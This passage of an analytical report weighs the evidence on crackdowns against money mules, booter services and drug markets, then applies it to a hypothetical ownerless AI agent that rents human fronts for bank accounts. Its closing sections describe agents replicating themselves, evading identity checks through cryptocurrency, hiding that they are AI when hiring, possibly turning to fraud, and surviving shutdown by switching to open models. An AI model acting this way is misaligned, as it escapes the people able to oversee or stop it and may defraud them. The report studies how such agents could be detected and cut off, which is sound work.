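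Some evidence suggests that the pressure did increase. Infosecurity Magazine links mule activity in early 2025 partly to the cost of living. Criminals also seem to have had more stolen money to move. Losses from scams that trick victims into making a bank transfer rose by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, in 248,070 cases, according to Which?, a British consumer organisation.

But fraud figures can't settle the argument either. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of these scams, so victims have had a stronger reason to report them. The FCA's *Fighting financial crime* cites an estimate that only 13% of fraud incidents are reported. If that share rose to 15%, reported fraud would increase by about 15% even if the number of crimes stayed the same. The trends also depend on the measure used. In 2024, the year after round 9, the number of reported victims of investment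 fraud fell by 7.6%, but their losses grew by 5.1%.

To find out what would have happened without the sweeps, researchers would need a similar group of countries or regions that had none. EMMA doesn't provide one, because it ran in more than 20 countries at once, and those that joined were probably the ones whose police and banks already took mules seriously. The sweeps might also have affected countries that stayed out. Recruiters could move there to avoid the police, which would make the sweeps look more effective than they were. Publicity could also cross the border and deter recruits there, which would make the sweeps look less effective.

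The end of the published rounds doesn't help much in judging whether the supply of mules shrank. Removals for financial crime in Britain rose by 29% in 2023/24, when round 9 took place, and by only 11% the year after, when no round is known to have taken place. A change in how hard banks looked is a more likely explanation than customers misbehaving more during a sweep, but nobody has a measure of muling that researchers could use to correct for this. The FCA acknowledges that there is no measure of the total amount of money laundering in the UK.

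Even within one country, regions differ too much for a casual comparison to show whether a crackdown worked. At one British provider, the number of frozen mule accounts more than doubled in Wales in the year to July 2024, and rose by 75% in the East of England and 70% in the South East, according to *Money mule cases jump as young account holders targeted*. If police had run a sweep only in the South East that year, they could have claimed that it slowed growth there compared with Wales, even if it had no effect.

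Europol could have avoided part of this problem by randomly assigning half the participating countries to run their sweep in spring and the other half in autumn. If banks in every country had reported how many mules they removed each month, using the same definition, researchers could have compared the two groups during the summer. With about 26 very different countries, they would probably have detected only a large effect. That would still have been informative, because EMMA removes so few mules that it could have a large effect only by deterring people or stopping recruiters.

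## Have other kinds of crackdown done better?

Police can also put pressure on mules without yearly sweeps. They can break up a group that recruits mules, as Romanian, French and British investigators did in 2025, or punish people year-round for lending their accounts, as China has since 2020. Parliament can also make those people easier to convict, as Singapore's did in 2023. Of these efforts, only China's dealt with far more people than EMMA and the Money Mule Initiative, and nobody has shown that accounts became scarce there.

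The best measurements come from other illegal markets. When police shut down websites that sold drugs or cyberattacks, business usually fell for three weeks to three months and then recovered.

### Taking down one network

On 9 April 2025, UK police arrested seven suspects and Romanian authorities took preventative measures against 13 more. According to Eurojust (2025), the group had made at least €3 million, mainly by emailing fake invoices to companies and individuals. It recruited hundreds of mules and sent them to the UK to open bank accounts. It also laundered some of the money from Romania, using British SIM cards and forged residence documents.

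If a sweep had caught 50 of these mules, the group could have sent 50 more to Britain. Arresting the people who sent them should do more damage, but it takes a long time. Romanian investigators opened the case in 2020, over frauds dating back to 2018, so the group may have kept recruiting for years during the investigation. The sums in the case are also small next to the £576.4 million that British victims lost to bank transfer scams in 2025.

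Spanish and Ukrainian police announced a similar case in March 2026, after a two-year investigation and a day of raids in June 2025. The Brussels Times reports 12 arrests in Spain and 55 victims. The organisers recruited Ukrainian women from areas badly hit by the war who had temporary protection in Spain. They brought each woman to Spain, went with her to open bank accounts, and sent her home soon after. They then used the accounts to get payment cards for online betting, and made an estimated €4.75 million. Police froze, blocked or at least identified 153 accounts in 11 countries.

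A warning letter would have achieved little here, because the women had left the country and the organisers were using the accounts. A sweep could easily have counted the women as mules, but the Spanish investigators treated them as victims.

Some recruiters work for hire. Investment International describes a group that stole more than €10 million in cryptocurrency from wealthy investors but didn't know how to launder it, so it paid two mule-recruiting networks to do it. Raids in France, Italy and Romania led to 11 detentions, again after two years of work. If such networks serve several groups of fraudsters, closing one could disrupt all of those groups, though they can also hire another network.

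These three investigations ended in arrests or other measures against 43 people. For comparison, police identified 474 recruiters in round 9 of EMMA, though they may not have arrested them all. Nobody seems to have checked whether other recruiters took over the business in any of the three cases.

### China's campaign against lent cards

In October 2020, Chinese authorities began a nationwide "card-breaking" campaign against people who sell or rent out bank cards and SIM cards. Du Hangwei, a vice-minister of public security, called illegally registered cards the biggest reason for the high rate of telecom fraud (Yang, 2021, *Crackdown on illegal use of bank and phone cards*). In the first three months, police arrested about 148,000 suspects, and the authorities punished 8,869 business outlets and institutions connected with the trade.

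After a year, China had punished about 450,000 people, plus more than 1,000 bank and phone company employees, according to Xinhua's *China continues to see fewer telecom, online fraud cases* (2021). That is seven times as many people as EMMA and the American sweeps identified or acted against in all their rounds combined.

China is also so large that the 450,000 people come to only about 32 per 100,000 inhabitants. British banks remove about 320 mules per 100,000 inhabitants a year, according to the FCA's figures, which is roughly ten times the rate. But having an account closed is a much milder penalty than being detained, and Chinese banks must have frozen many cards whose owners the police never punished. There doesn't seem to be a published total for those cards.

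### Did accounts become scarce in China?

The Ministry of Public Security claimed in October 2021 that the campaign had "significantly increased the cost of committing fraud". It also reported fewer fraud cases from June to August than in the same months of 2020. Xinhua's report gives no figures for the fall in cases or the cost of committing fraud.

The price of a rented account would be the best evidence. Caixin's *How Illegal Online Gambling Launders $153 Billion From China* (2020) gives prices from about the time the campaign started. Laundering platforms advertised for part-time workers on social media and paid each recruit 500 to 1,000 yuan (roughly $75 to $150) for an identity number, bank cards, a phone number and the security key for online banking. A full set of company documents and accounts sold for 1,500 to 2,000 yuan. Recruits could also earn 1% to 2% of the money they moved.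 Comparable prices from 2022 would show whether the ministry was right, but none appear to exist.

Chinese police solved 41% fewer fraud cases in 2025 than in 2021. The number fell from over 441,000 in 2021 (Yang, *Authorities declare war on cybercriminals*, 2022) to 294,000 in 2024 (Xinhua, *China cracks 294,000 telecom fraud cases in sweeping campaign*, 2025), and then to 258,000 in 2025. These are solved cases, not reported ones, and police might solve fewer because there is less fraud or because the remaining fraudsters are harder to catch.

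The timing doesn't fit the card campaign very well either. *Crackdown on telecom fraud yields results* (Wang, 2025) reports that police solved about 1.74 million cases between 2021 and July 2025. Subtracting the known years and half of the 2025 total leaves roughly 440,000 a year for 2022 and 2023. So the number of solved cases stayed level for the first three full years of the campaign, then fell by a third in 2024. Over the same period, joint operations with countries including Myanmar, Thailand and Cambodia dismantled more than 2,000 overseas fraud dens and captured more than 80,000 suspects. Those raids could explain the drop at least as well as the card arrests could.

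Yicai Global (2026) puts the fraud-linked funds that police froze in 2025 at 21.7 million yuan. The correct figure is most likely 21.7 billion, because 21.7 million would be only 84 yuan (about $12) for each solved case.

### What Chinese fraudsters did instead

Since late 2023, some fraudsters have had victims send cash or gold by courier. Caixin's *Digital Scammers Find Analog Opportunity Exploiting Delivery Rules* (2025) describes how Chen Zhen, a woman in Beijing, sent two parcels containing 482,000 yuan (about $67,000) through Huolala, a freight delivery app. The fraudsters told her to label the cash as beauty accessories and add flowers or milk so each parcel looked like a gift. Drivers rarely open parcels, and Huolala describes itself as an intermediary, so it has fewer duties than a licensed carrier.

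In this method the delivery driver does the mule's job without lending anyone an account, so card controls can't stop it. Caixin attributes the shift to those controls, which makes the shift stronger evidence of displacement than anything from EMMA. But the method is still a small part of the problem. Victims have lost hundreds of millions of yuan to it, compared with the 21.7 billion that police probably froze in a single year.

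It is harder to show that the campaign pushed the trade abroad. The laundering platforms Caixin described in December 2020, only two months into the campaign, already kept their servers offshore and used Tether, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. The trade also continues inside China. *Nation ups ante against telecom fraud* (Yang, 2026) reports that suppliers there still provide fraud rings with bank accounts, business licences and company accounts, more than five years after the campaign began.

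### The cost to people who lent a card

Luo Ye (not his real name), from Sichuan, answered an advert for temporary work in August 2023 and handed over a bank card, which criminals used to move money. Police detained him for ten days. When he came out, all his cards were frozen, and for a time his employer couldn't pay his wages into an account (Qin, 2024, *New Regulations on Telecom Fraud*). With a certificate from the police, he got one card working again, but only at a bank counter. Under Sichuan's rules, he couldn't open a new account or bank online for five years.

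Unlike a warning letter, that penalty removes people's means of offending as well as deterring them. It also falls on people who were partly deceived, as Luo seems to have been. National rules in force since December 2024 shortened the bars to two or three years, with written notice and a right of appeal. The rules apply to people who sell, rent or lend accounts as well as to fraudsters, according to Asia News Network's *China to toughen measures against cyberfraud*.

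The safeguards may not last. The Ministry of Public Security published a draft cybercrime law in January 2026, and it was still at the ministerial stage when Caixin's *China proposes new law to dismantle cybercrime supply chains* (2026) appeared. Human Rights Watch's *China cybercrime bill entrenches censorship surveillance* (2026) objects that the draft would let police bar people from basic services, such as getting a SIM card, without a clear way to have the bar lifted. Police could use that power against dissidents. A country copying the campaign would have to decide how many of these controls it was willing to adopt to stop people lending bank cards.

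### Singapore's new offences

American prosecutors have to prove that a mule knew the money came from crime. Singapore's parliament lowered that requirement in May 2023 by making it an offence to launder money rashly or negligently. The change took effect in February 2024. Someone who lets another person use their account without taking reasonable steps to find out why can now go to prison for up to three years.

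In November 2025, parliament added caning as a penalty. Since the end of that year, scammers have faced a mandatory minimum of six strokes, and mules have faced up to 12 at the court's discretion.

Scam cases recorded by police in Singapore rose by 11% in the year the new offences came in, from 46,563 in 2023 to 51,501 in 2024. In the first half of 2025, police recorded 19,665 cases, about 26% fewer than a year earlier. The threat of caning can't have caused that fall, since the law had not yet passed. The 2023 offences might have contributed once word of convictions spread, but banks and the government introduced many other anti-scam measures in the same period. The figures also count scams rather than mules, so they don't show how many mules go unnoticed.

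Easier convictions will probably deter more people than harsher sentences. For the student weighing a £500 fee, doubling the penalty would raise its expected cost only from about £101 to £202. The penalty would have to be almost five times as heavy before she would refuse on financial grounds. A law that lets prosecutors convict mules who never asked questions instead raises her chance of being punished. Caning may frighten people more than this calculation suggests, but only if they have heard of it and realise that it applies to lending an account.

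### How long does fear of the police last?

A crackdown can keep deterring people after it ends, because they don't know it has ended. Criminologists call this residual deterrence. It wears off as people break the law and find they aren't caught.

By 1990, researchers had studied 18 police crackdowns on offences such as drunk driving and street drug dealing. In 15 of them offending fell at first, but in most of the longer ones the effect began to fade after a short time, sometimes while the police were still there. Five of the studies had data from after the crackdown and found that some deterrence remained. In two of those, the remaining deterrence lasted longer than the crackdown had. This suggested that police would get more from short crackdowns that moved from one target to another than from long ones, since some deterrence would remain at each target after officers left.

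The idea may fit mule sweeps less well than drunk-driving checkpoints, although it is attractive because the sweeps are short. Drunk drivers pass the same checkpoint many times and can notice when it has gone, but a mule who makes one transfer has no such experience to learn from and probably never knew there was a sweep.

### Cyberattacks for hire

Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with so much internet traffic that it stops working. A month's subscription costs about $10 to $20, and many customers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured what police action did to this market. It counted attacks each week from June 2016 to April 2019, using decoy servers that booter operators mistake for machines they can exploit.

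Their model predicts the weekly number of attacks from the long-term trend and the season, then estimates how far the actual number fell below that after police action. For the FBI's seizure of 15 booter domains in December 2018, the coefficient was −0.393. The model works with logarithms, so this means attacks were e^−0.393, or about 0.68, times their expected level, a drop of 32%. The researchers found five periods in which attacks fell significantly below the prediction.

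| Event | Date | Change in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section | October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing of a man involved with the booter vDOS | December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of Webstresser, a large booter | April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software, and other actions | October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
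| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators | December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

Collier and colleagues looked for dips in attacks first and then matched them to events, so the table leaves out police actions that had no visible effect. Two large dips followed sentencings, but they conclude that court cases had no consistent effect. The takedown of Webstresser backfired in the Netherlands, where attacks on targets more than doubled, presumably as revenge on the Dutch police who had led it.

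In *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp and colleagues studied the December 2018 seizures using traffic data from internet providers and also found a temporary reduction, though a smaller one. Collier and colleagues suggest this may be because Kopp's team looked at only four months and so couldn't allow for the usual rise at Christmas.

Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, when the FBI seized the domains of 48 booters, half of those in operation. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues tracked the effects in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), using web traffic, chat channels and millions of attack records. Over half of the seized sites came back at new addresses, typically within a day, but customers had trouble finding them, and they got 80% to 90% fewer visitors than before. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, but for six weeks at most. A second wave of seizures in May 2023 had hardly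 any effect.

A 30% drop that lasts ten weeks cuts a year's total by only about 6%. So even if a round of EMMA had done as well as the FBI did in 2018, the yearly British figures on mules would probably not have shown it.

### Warnings at the moment of temptation

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The adverts appeared only when someone in the UK searched for terms related to booters. According to Vu and colleagues, the campaign cost just a few thousand pounds.

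Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British targets with attacks on American ones, assuming that attackers and victims tend to live in the same country. During 2017, attacks rose in both countries, with a slope of 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US on a common index. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to −0.1. If the British slope had risen by as much as the American one, it would have been 4.7. This is far better evidence than anybody has collected on #DontBeAMule, though it doesn't come from a randomised trial.

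The two papers share several authors but differ on how long the benefit lasted. The first calls the reduction "clear and lasting", while the second reports that the effect vanished shortly after the adverts stopped. The first paper's data fit the second description better, because British attacks stayed flat only until August 2018 and then rose sharply. The warnings worked while people were seeing them and for perhaps two months afterwards.

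A mule campaign can't copy this exactly, because a teenager who wants to attack a rival's connection has to search for a booter, whereas a recruiter usually contacts the mule, often through a friend. But many people search for work from home, and some look up a job offer that seems odd. Adverts shown alongside those searches could run all year for less than a police operation costs.

### Drug markets after Operation Onymous

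In November 2014, in Operation Onymous, police from the United States and 16 European countries arrested 17 people and shut down several websites where people bought drugs with bitcoin. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?*, tracked five of the largest markets, including three that police closed, for 41 weeks up to the operation and 21 weeks after it. They counted dealers and listings, and used customer reviews as a stand-in for sales. The sites were often unreachable, which left gaps in the data, so they looked at trends and didn't run statistical tests.

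Sales fell for about nine weeks, even on the two markets that police had left alone. The number of active dealers was almost back to its earlier level within a month, and sales soon rose well above their earlier level. Prices hardly moved, whereas a real shortage of dealers should have let the remaining ones charge more, just as a shortage of mules should raise mules' commissions.

The figures in this study don't clearly show that dealers simply moved to other markets, although Chua (2021) cites it for that claim. Of the dealers who had sold only on the closed markets, just 6% were selling on the two surviving ones four weeks later, and 8% after twelve weeks. Others may have returned under new names or gone to smaller sites. Many may also have quit and been replaced by new dealers, though the outcome for police was the same either way.

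After four weeks, a quarter of the dealers on the surviving markets had stopped selling. The operation may have scared some of them off, but dealers on these sites seldom last long anyway, and the study doesn't say how many would normally quit in that time. The FBI's 15% also lacks a normal rate for comparison.

*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions*, a study of 39 markets, found 627 fewer sellers after Onymous, a police operation in 17 countries. It found 910 fewer after Evolution, then the largest market, closed a few months later because its administrators stole their customers' bitcoins. Losing the largest market hurt the trade more than the police operation had, but the trade survived both. The market Archetyp had over half a million users by the time European police took it down in June 2025, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational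 Organized Crime's *An archetypal drug market*.

### What made an effect last, and did the mule sweeps have it?

The longest effect among the booter cases, 13 weeks, followed the closure of a forum section where sellers advertised and customers compared them. Several sites tried to replace it, but the market stayed scattered over many small chat channels. Closing a shared meeting place makes business harder for everyone, including the competitors who would mostly benefit if a single seller were arrested. EMMA and the Money Mule Initiative mostly dealt with mules one at a time. Recruiters find people through social media adverts and job groups, which are the nearest equivalents to the forum, and neither programme has reported how many of those it removed.

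Cutting off payments also seems to have worked better than arrests. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, the operators switched to bitcoin, but only 11% of the vDOS customers who had used PayPal switched too, according to earlier research that Collier and colleagues cite. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators. Most booter customers spend a few dollars and won't go to much trouble to pay, whereas a fraudster with €50,000 to move will. But a payment company's ban doesn't end after three months, and banks that close mule accounts all year apply the same kind of pressure.

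The European sweeps were poorly timed for residual deterrence. From 2018 to 2022, EMMA ran every autumn and ended in November. Even if each round had deterred recruits for another ten weeks, matching the FBI's best result, the effect would have ended by mid-February, seven months before the next round. Recruiters could also have predicted the dates from news reports. In 2023, EMMA ran in June, October and November, which was closer to what the older research recommended.

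Publicity about money muling was also badly timed. The British adverts reached people while they were looking for an attack to buy, whereas Europol's posters and press releases came out once a year, and most people who saw them had no offer to consider. American warning letters were better targeted, since they named the recipient's own transfers, but they arrived after the recipient had moved the money.

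## What does the record predict for an AI agent that rents human fronts?

Police sweeps like EMMA and the Money Mule Initiative would probably not cut an ownerless AI agent off from human fronts. An agent that used ten fronts, each staying a year on average, would have to replace ten a year even without sweeps. A yearly sweep as effective as the one in the earlier model of mule supply would raise that to 11. Banks, hosting companies and AI developers could do the agent more harm than a sweep, especially if all its fronts came from one recruiter.

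Nobody seems to have documented an AI agent that rents human fronts. Researchers have tested some of the skills it would need, and AI agents have hired people, but in the best-documented cases a person or company paid the bills and held the accounts.

### The scenario

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe an AI system that earns enough to keep itself running without continuing human involvement. A developer might release one for profit or as an experiment and then lose interest, and the agent would carry on. Its expected income would have to cover its costs:

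E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is revenue over some period, such as a week. The costs, in order, are running the AI model, outside tools, rented servers, fees on cryptocurrency transactions, and work wasted on failed attempts. The formula has no term for human fronts. An agent that needed them would also have to pay their commissions and cover any money they kept.

An agent that covers its own costs still stops if someone shuts down its only server, so it would also have to copy itself. Qu and colleagues reason that it would survive if it launched working copies faster than others could shut them down. If a copy lasts a month on average, each one has to launch more than one new copy a month. Each copy also has to pay for its own server, so an agent that can barely afford one server couldn't keep copying itself at that rate.

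Qu and colleagues expect an agent to avoid banks' identity checks by using cryptocurrency, because anyone or anything that holds a wallet's keys controls the money. Some sellers of cloud computing and access to AI models already accept cryptocurrency. They also expect agents to hire people through RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can post jobs, but their examples are physical tasks, including drug distribution. The idea that an agent would rent bank accounts is an inference from its lack of identity. It would need those accounts if its customers paid by bank transfer or through a platform that checks who is being paid.

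Qu and colleagues accept that no agent can reliably support itself yet. They reply to sceptics that an agent only has to be profitable in a narrow field or for part of the time, and that governments and cloud companies can make such agents rarer but can't prevent them entirely. This is a reasonable argument that ownerless agents are possible, but it doesn't show that they would be common or last long.

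### What tests have found

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models could copy themselves across the internet. Its test set, RepliBench, includes passing Know Your Customer checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

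The 11 tests behind the 60% figure cover obtaining a model's files, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it and staying there. None of these categories is about earning money, and the 60% isn't a pass rate for identity checks. In a separate comparison, models did best at simplified versions of obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves and staying in place. The Institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had no evidence of any trying to copy itself unprompted. Models have improved, so today's would probably score higher.

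The evidence that AI agents can earn money is weaker. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test in which leading agents completed about 2.5% of the freelance work they were given. They also cite a developer's claim that his agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. One AI company puts the cost of running its model at about $1 an hour, or $168 a week. If the developer's agent cost that much and had no other expenses, it would clear $32. If a front also took 10% of the $200, the mule's commission in Florêncio and Herley's example, the agent would be left with $12.

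An agent might use stolen identities instead of renting human fronts. The Decoder's *Generative AI turns identity theft into an industrial-scale operation* summarises a Bloomberg investigation that described AI agents contacting several banks at once under different identities, though human fraudsters were using those agents.

### What has happened outside tests

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six AI agents on the open internet for about 12 weeks. Every use of the AI model cost the agents money, and an agent that ran out counted as dead. They began with a balance of $600. None earned enough to keep going, so from 9 May the researchers provided an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June, a stranger bought one agent's book of essays for $5.

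The researchers also had to create the agents' accounts. Phone verification and other sign-up checks are designed for human users, and Masumori and colleagues write that an agent can't obtain an identity or a wallet on its own. Qu and colleagues would dispute the claim about wallets, since software can generate the keys to one. Opening an account on the sites where customers pay is harder. The researchers in effect acted as fronts, openly and willingly, and one small team was enough for six agents.

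The researchers had removed a default instruction that told the agents not to seek resources or preserve themselves, and they still saw no attempts to escape their control or grab resources. But they were monitoring the agents and could stop any of them, so this is weak evidence of how an unsupervised agent would behave.

AI agents have already recruited staff. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna posted job adverts, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Luna did not always disclose that it was an AI. Fortune (2026) reports that it hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. The shop hasn't made a profit, according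 to The Next Web. An ownerless agent would have no company to sign the contracts or cover the losses.

RentAHuman is closer to the scenario. It opened in February 2026 and, by its own count, has signed up more than 776,000 people (JURIST, *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, 2026). Semafor reports that an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer when supplies were low.

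The site is probably much less busy than these figures suggest. Semafor mentions more than 11,000 job adverts, but *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected all the public listings on 20 February and found 303, offering 12,049 places. Semafor's figure therefore probably counts places rather than adverts. Few places were filled, though the paper is inconsistent about the share, giving 2.4% (295 places) in one passage and 0.8% in another.

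Of the 303 listings, 99 came through channels meant for software. People can use these channels too, so an AI may not have written them. One listing on the site offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform and drew 35 applications. Mehta and Deshkumar call it "textbook money-mule recruitment", but they don't show that the poster was an AI or that anyone was paid. The price matches the top of the range Caixin reported for Chinese recruits in 2020. Five other listings, all posted through software channels, offered a few dollars in cryptocurrency to people who would register on financial platforms and pass the identity checks. The posters probably wanted the referral bonuses, not the accounts.

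### How many fronts would the agent have to replace?

In the earlier model, a group of N mules loses N × (r + h) members each year, where r is the ordinary exit rate and h is the rate of removal by sweeps. An agent that always needs N fronts has to replace everyone who leaves. With ten fronts, r = 1 and h = 0.1, it has to recruit 10 × 1.1 = 11 replacements a year. The table keeps h at 0.1 and changes the other numbers.

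| Fronts needed | Average stay without sweeps | Replacements a year without sweeps | Replacements a year with sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | one month | 120 | 121 |
| 10 | one year | 10 | 11 |
| 10 | four years | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | one year | 1 | 1.1 |

Because of sweeps, an agent with ten fronts has to recruit one more replacement a year, however long its fronts stay. The proportional increase is largest for an agent whose fronts stay four years, which has to recruit 40% more of them, although it still recruits the fewest overall.

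The value of h is invented and probably too high. By the earlier calculation, sweeps caused at most 4.6% of departures in round 9 of EMMA in Britain. At that limit, an agent with ten fronts who stay a year would need about 10.5 replacements a year.

The extra recruiting would also be cheap. At the price in the RentAHuman listing, an eleventh front would add $150 to the agent's yearly costs, less than 2% of the $8,760 it costs to run a model for a year at $1 an hour. Sweeps might frighten recruits into asking for more, but each of the 11 would have to charge about $800 before recruitment cost as much as running the model.

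Delay is a greater risk for an agent with a single front. If finding a replacement takes two weeks, ordinary departures leave the agent without an account for 13 or 14 days in an average year, and sweeps raise that to about 15 days.

### Where the agent would be harder to stop than a fraudster

Sweeps mostly start from payments that banks report as suspicious. If an agent earns its money by writing software that works, its customers have no reason to complain, and the removal rate could be far below 0.1.

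North Korea's remote workers are the nearest human precedent. They took jobs at American and European companies under other people's identities, in some cases by paying account holders for access. According to PYMNTS's *Fake Worker Scams Swamp Remote Hires* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, they got into more than 300 American companies between 2020 and 2024 and earned at least $6.8 million. When a Google security adviser told one client that a worker was a North Korean operative, the client asked if he was sure, "because he's one of our best employees". An employer who is happy with the work is unlikely to report it. US authorities eventually uncovered the scheme, but they had a strong reason to look because the wages went to the North Korean government.

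However, an agent might not stay honest. Qu and colleagues warn that one built to maximise its income could find that illegal work pays better. If it started defrauding people, victims would complain, and police could find its fronts the way they find other mules.

Renting out an account for honestly earned money doesn't appear to be a general offence in US federal law or across the EU. The main US money laundering laws and the EU's 2018 money laundering directive apply only to the proceeds of crime. A front could still break other laws, such as by lying to a bank to get the account or hiding income from the tax authorities, and EU countries also have their own rules. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of AI agents that handle money, says that agents moving money on a large scale could count as unregistered money services businesses.

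The standard American warning letter wouldn't fit these fronts either, because it tells recipients that their transfers are helping a fraud. China's approach would reach them more easily, since its penalties apply to people who rent out or lend their accounts.

Banks can close an account without proof of a criminal offence, but their rules weren't written for AI agents that rent human fronts. As *SoK* points out, identity checks assume the account holder is human, and it is unclear whether the customer is the agent's deployer or the company that made the model. If the deployer has disappeared, the bank can deal only with the front, who may have passed every check honestly years earlier.

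The agent may also need very few accounts. Thieves need many mules because banks soon freeze accounts that receive stolen money. An agent with satisfied customers could be paid through the same account for years, so a shortage of mules that would seriously disrupt a gang might hardly affect the agent.

If police followed a front's messages and payments, they would find software, which they can't arrest. Charging the front with conspiracy would probably fail if no other person was involved, because a conspiracy needs at least two people. But police could ask the hosting company to shut down the server, which would stop the agent if it had no other copies.

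Someone must also have launched the agent. Qu and colleagues think early versions are likely to share their income with the developer, because that gives developers a reason to build them. In one arrangement, the agent and developer use the same wallet, so the agent isn't fully ownerless, and police who found the developer could cut off the money. An agent with its own wallet would keep running after the developer's arrest.

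### Where the agent would be easier to stop

The replacement calculation assumes that police catch fronts one at a time. If they do, an agent with ten fronts loses one to the police in an average year. If all ten came from one recruiter, and police have a 10% chance each year of catching him and everyone he supplied, the average loss is the same, but the agent loses all ten at once, about once a decade. The Romanian group that police broke up in 2025 had recruited hundreds of mules, so a recruiter on that scale could easily supply all ten.

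After such a loss, the agent would have to pay its running costs from savings. At $1 an hour, the $600 that the OpenLife agents started with would last 25 days. If the agent needed longer than that to find another front, it would stop running. It could stop sooner if the savings were in the closed accounts, or if its servers were rented in a front's name.

The fronts could also steal from the agent. Suppose a front receives $1,000 a month for the agent and keeps $100 as pay. A front who keeps the whole $1,000 gets ten months' pay at once. The agent can't sue, because no legal system recognises it as a person. Human recruiters have the same problem and sometimes use threats. The agent could make threats too, but it would need to hire someone to carry them out.

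Current agents are also easy to deceive. One of the OpenLife agents used an access key from a stranger's email to run a command before checking who the sender was. Masumori and colleagues report that the agents later kept a record of how far to trust each contact. Such a record might help an agent avoid a front who had already cheated it, but not one who was waiting for a larger payment before cheating it.

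Some people may refuse to work for an AI, or may report it to the police. Most mules in the Home Office survey were drawn in through personal ties, and an AI agent has no relatives or old friends to ask. But it could pose as a romantic partner online, as fraudsters already do, and applicants on RentAHuman responded to strangers. Nobody seems to have tested whether people would be less willing to lend an account to an AI than to a human stranger.

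Workers can refuse an AI only if they know they are dealing with one. RentAHuman's own data labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through software channels. Mehta and Deshkumar want the site to disclose what kind of poster is behind each job. This would help workers who care, but the site would need a reliable way to check what each poster is.

Banks may be able to spot the agent without a fraud report. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported in October 2026 that banks had detected personal AI agents in customers' accounts. Similar methods might reveal an account used by an ownerless agent. But as more customers let AI agents handle their banking, software activity will become a weaker sign that something is wrong.

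Police would probably pursue a dangerous AI agent much harder than an ordinary mule, and AI companies could help by cutting off its access to their models. Five of the six OpenLife agents depended on models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The sixth used a local model, which no company could switch off remotely. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute cited estimates that openly available models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. An agent that was cut off could keep operating by switching to an open model, though it would lose some ability.

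No case yet shows how well such a pursuit would work. The North Korean scheme is a discouraging comparison, because it was spreading to Europe in 2026 despite years of attention from US authorities. But a government supported that scheme, while an ownerless agent would have to find new fronts and money by itself.

### Are human fronts a choke point?

Florêncio and Herley argue that a thief with stolen passwords still needs a person who can sign for the money. Similarly, the OpenLife agents could write and sell a book but needed people to set up their accounts. If every bank and platform insisted on a responsible person, an ownerless agent would have to find a front before it could do much business.

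*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a set of checks along these lines, called Know Your Agent. A company dealing with an AI agent would ask which legal person stands behind it, what it can do, what it may spend and what evidence links its actions to instructions. It would also establish who can pause the agent or fix problems. A front could falsely claim to be the owner, just as mules lie to banks. But the front would then be answerable for whatever the agent did, and many people who would lend an account for $150 might refuse that risk.

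This position is stronger if banks and platforms do most of the enforcement. British banks alone remove far more mules than the sweeps do, and cutting off payments seems to have hurt booter services more than arrests did.

Job sites could screen their listings too. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple rules on the 303 RentAHuman listings, checking for signs such as requests to create accounts or to move the conversation to another app. The rules flagged 52 listings, and only one of those was harmless. The rules would probably do worse on new listings, since the researchers wrote them after classifying these 303, and posters could change their wording.

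One argument for the opposing position is that criminals easily replace what they lose, as online drug markets did after Operation Onymous. Recruiters can also use people with long-established accounts, whom stricter checks on new customers would miss. Qu and colleagues add that cryptocurrency lets an agent pay some of its suppliers without a bank. If its customers also paid in cryptocurrency, the agent might not need a front to handle its money.

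Closing the accounts of human fronts looks most useful against an agent that earns its money through fraud. Such an agent would keep losing accounts and need many fronts, and its victims would help police and banks find those fronts. An honest agent could manage with one or two, so it would be much harder to cut off, but so far honest agents have struggled to cover their running costs. If they become profitable, closing an account will stop one only if its savings run out before it finds another front. Nobody has measured how long that search would take.
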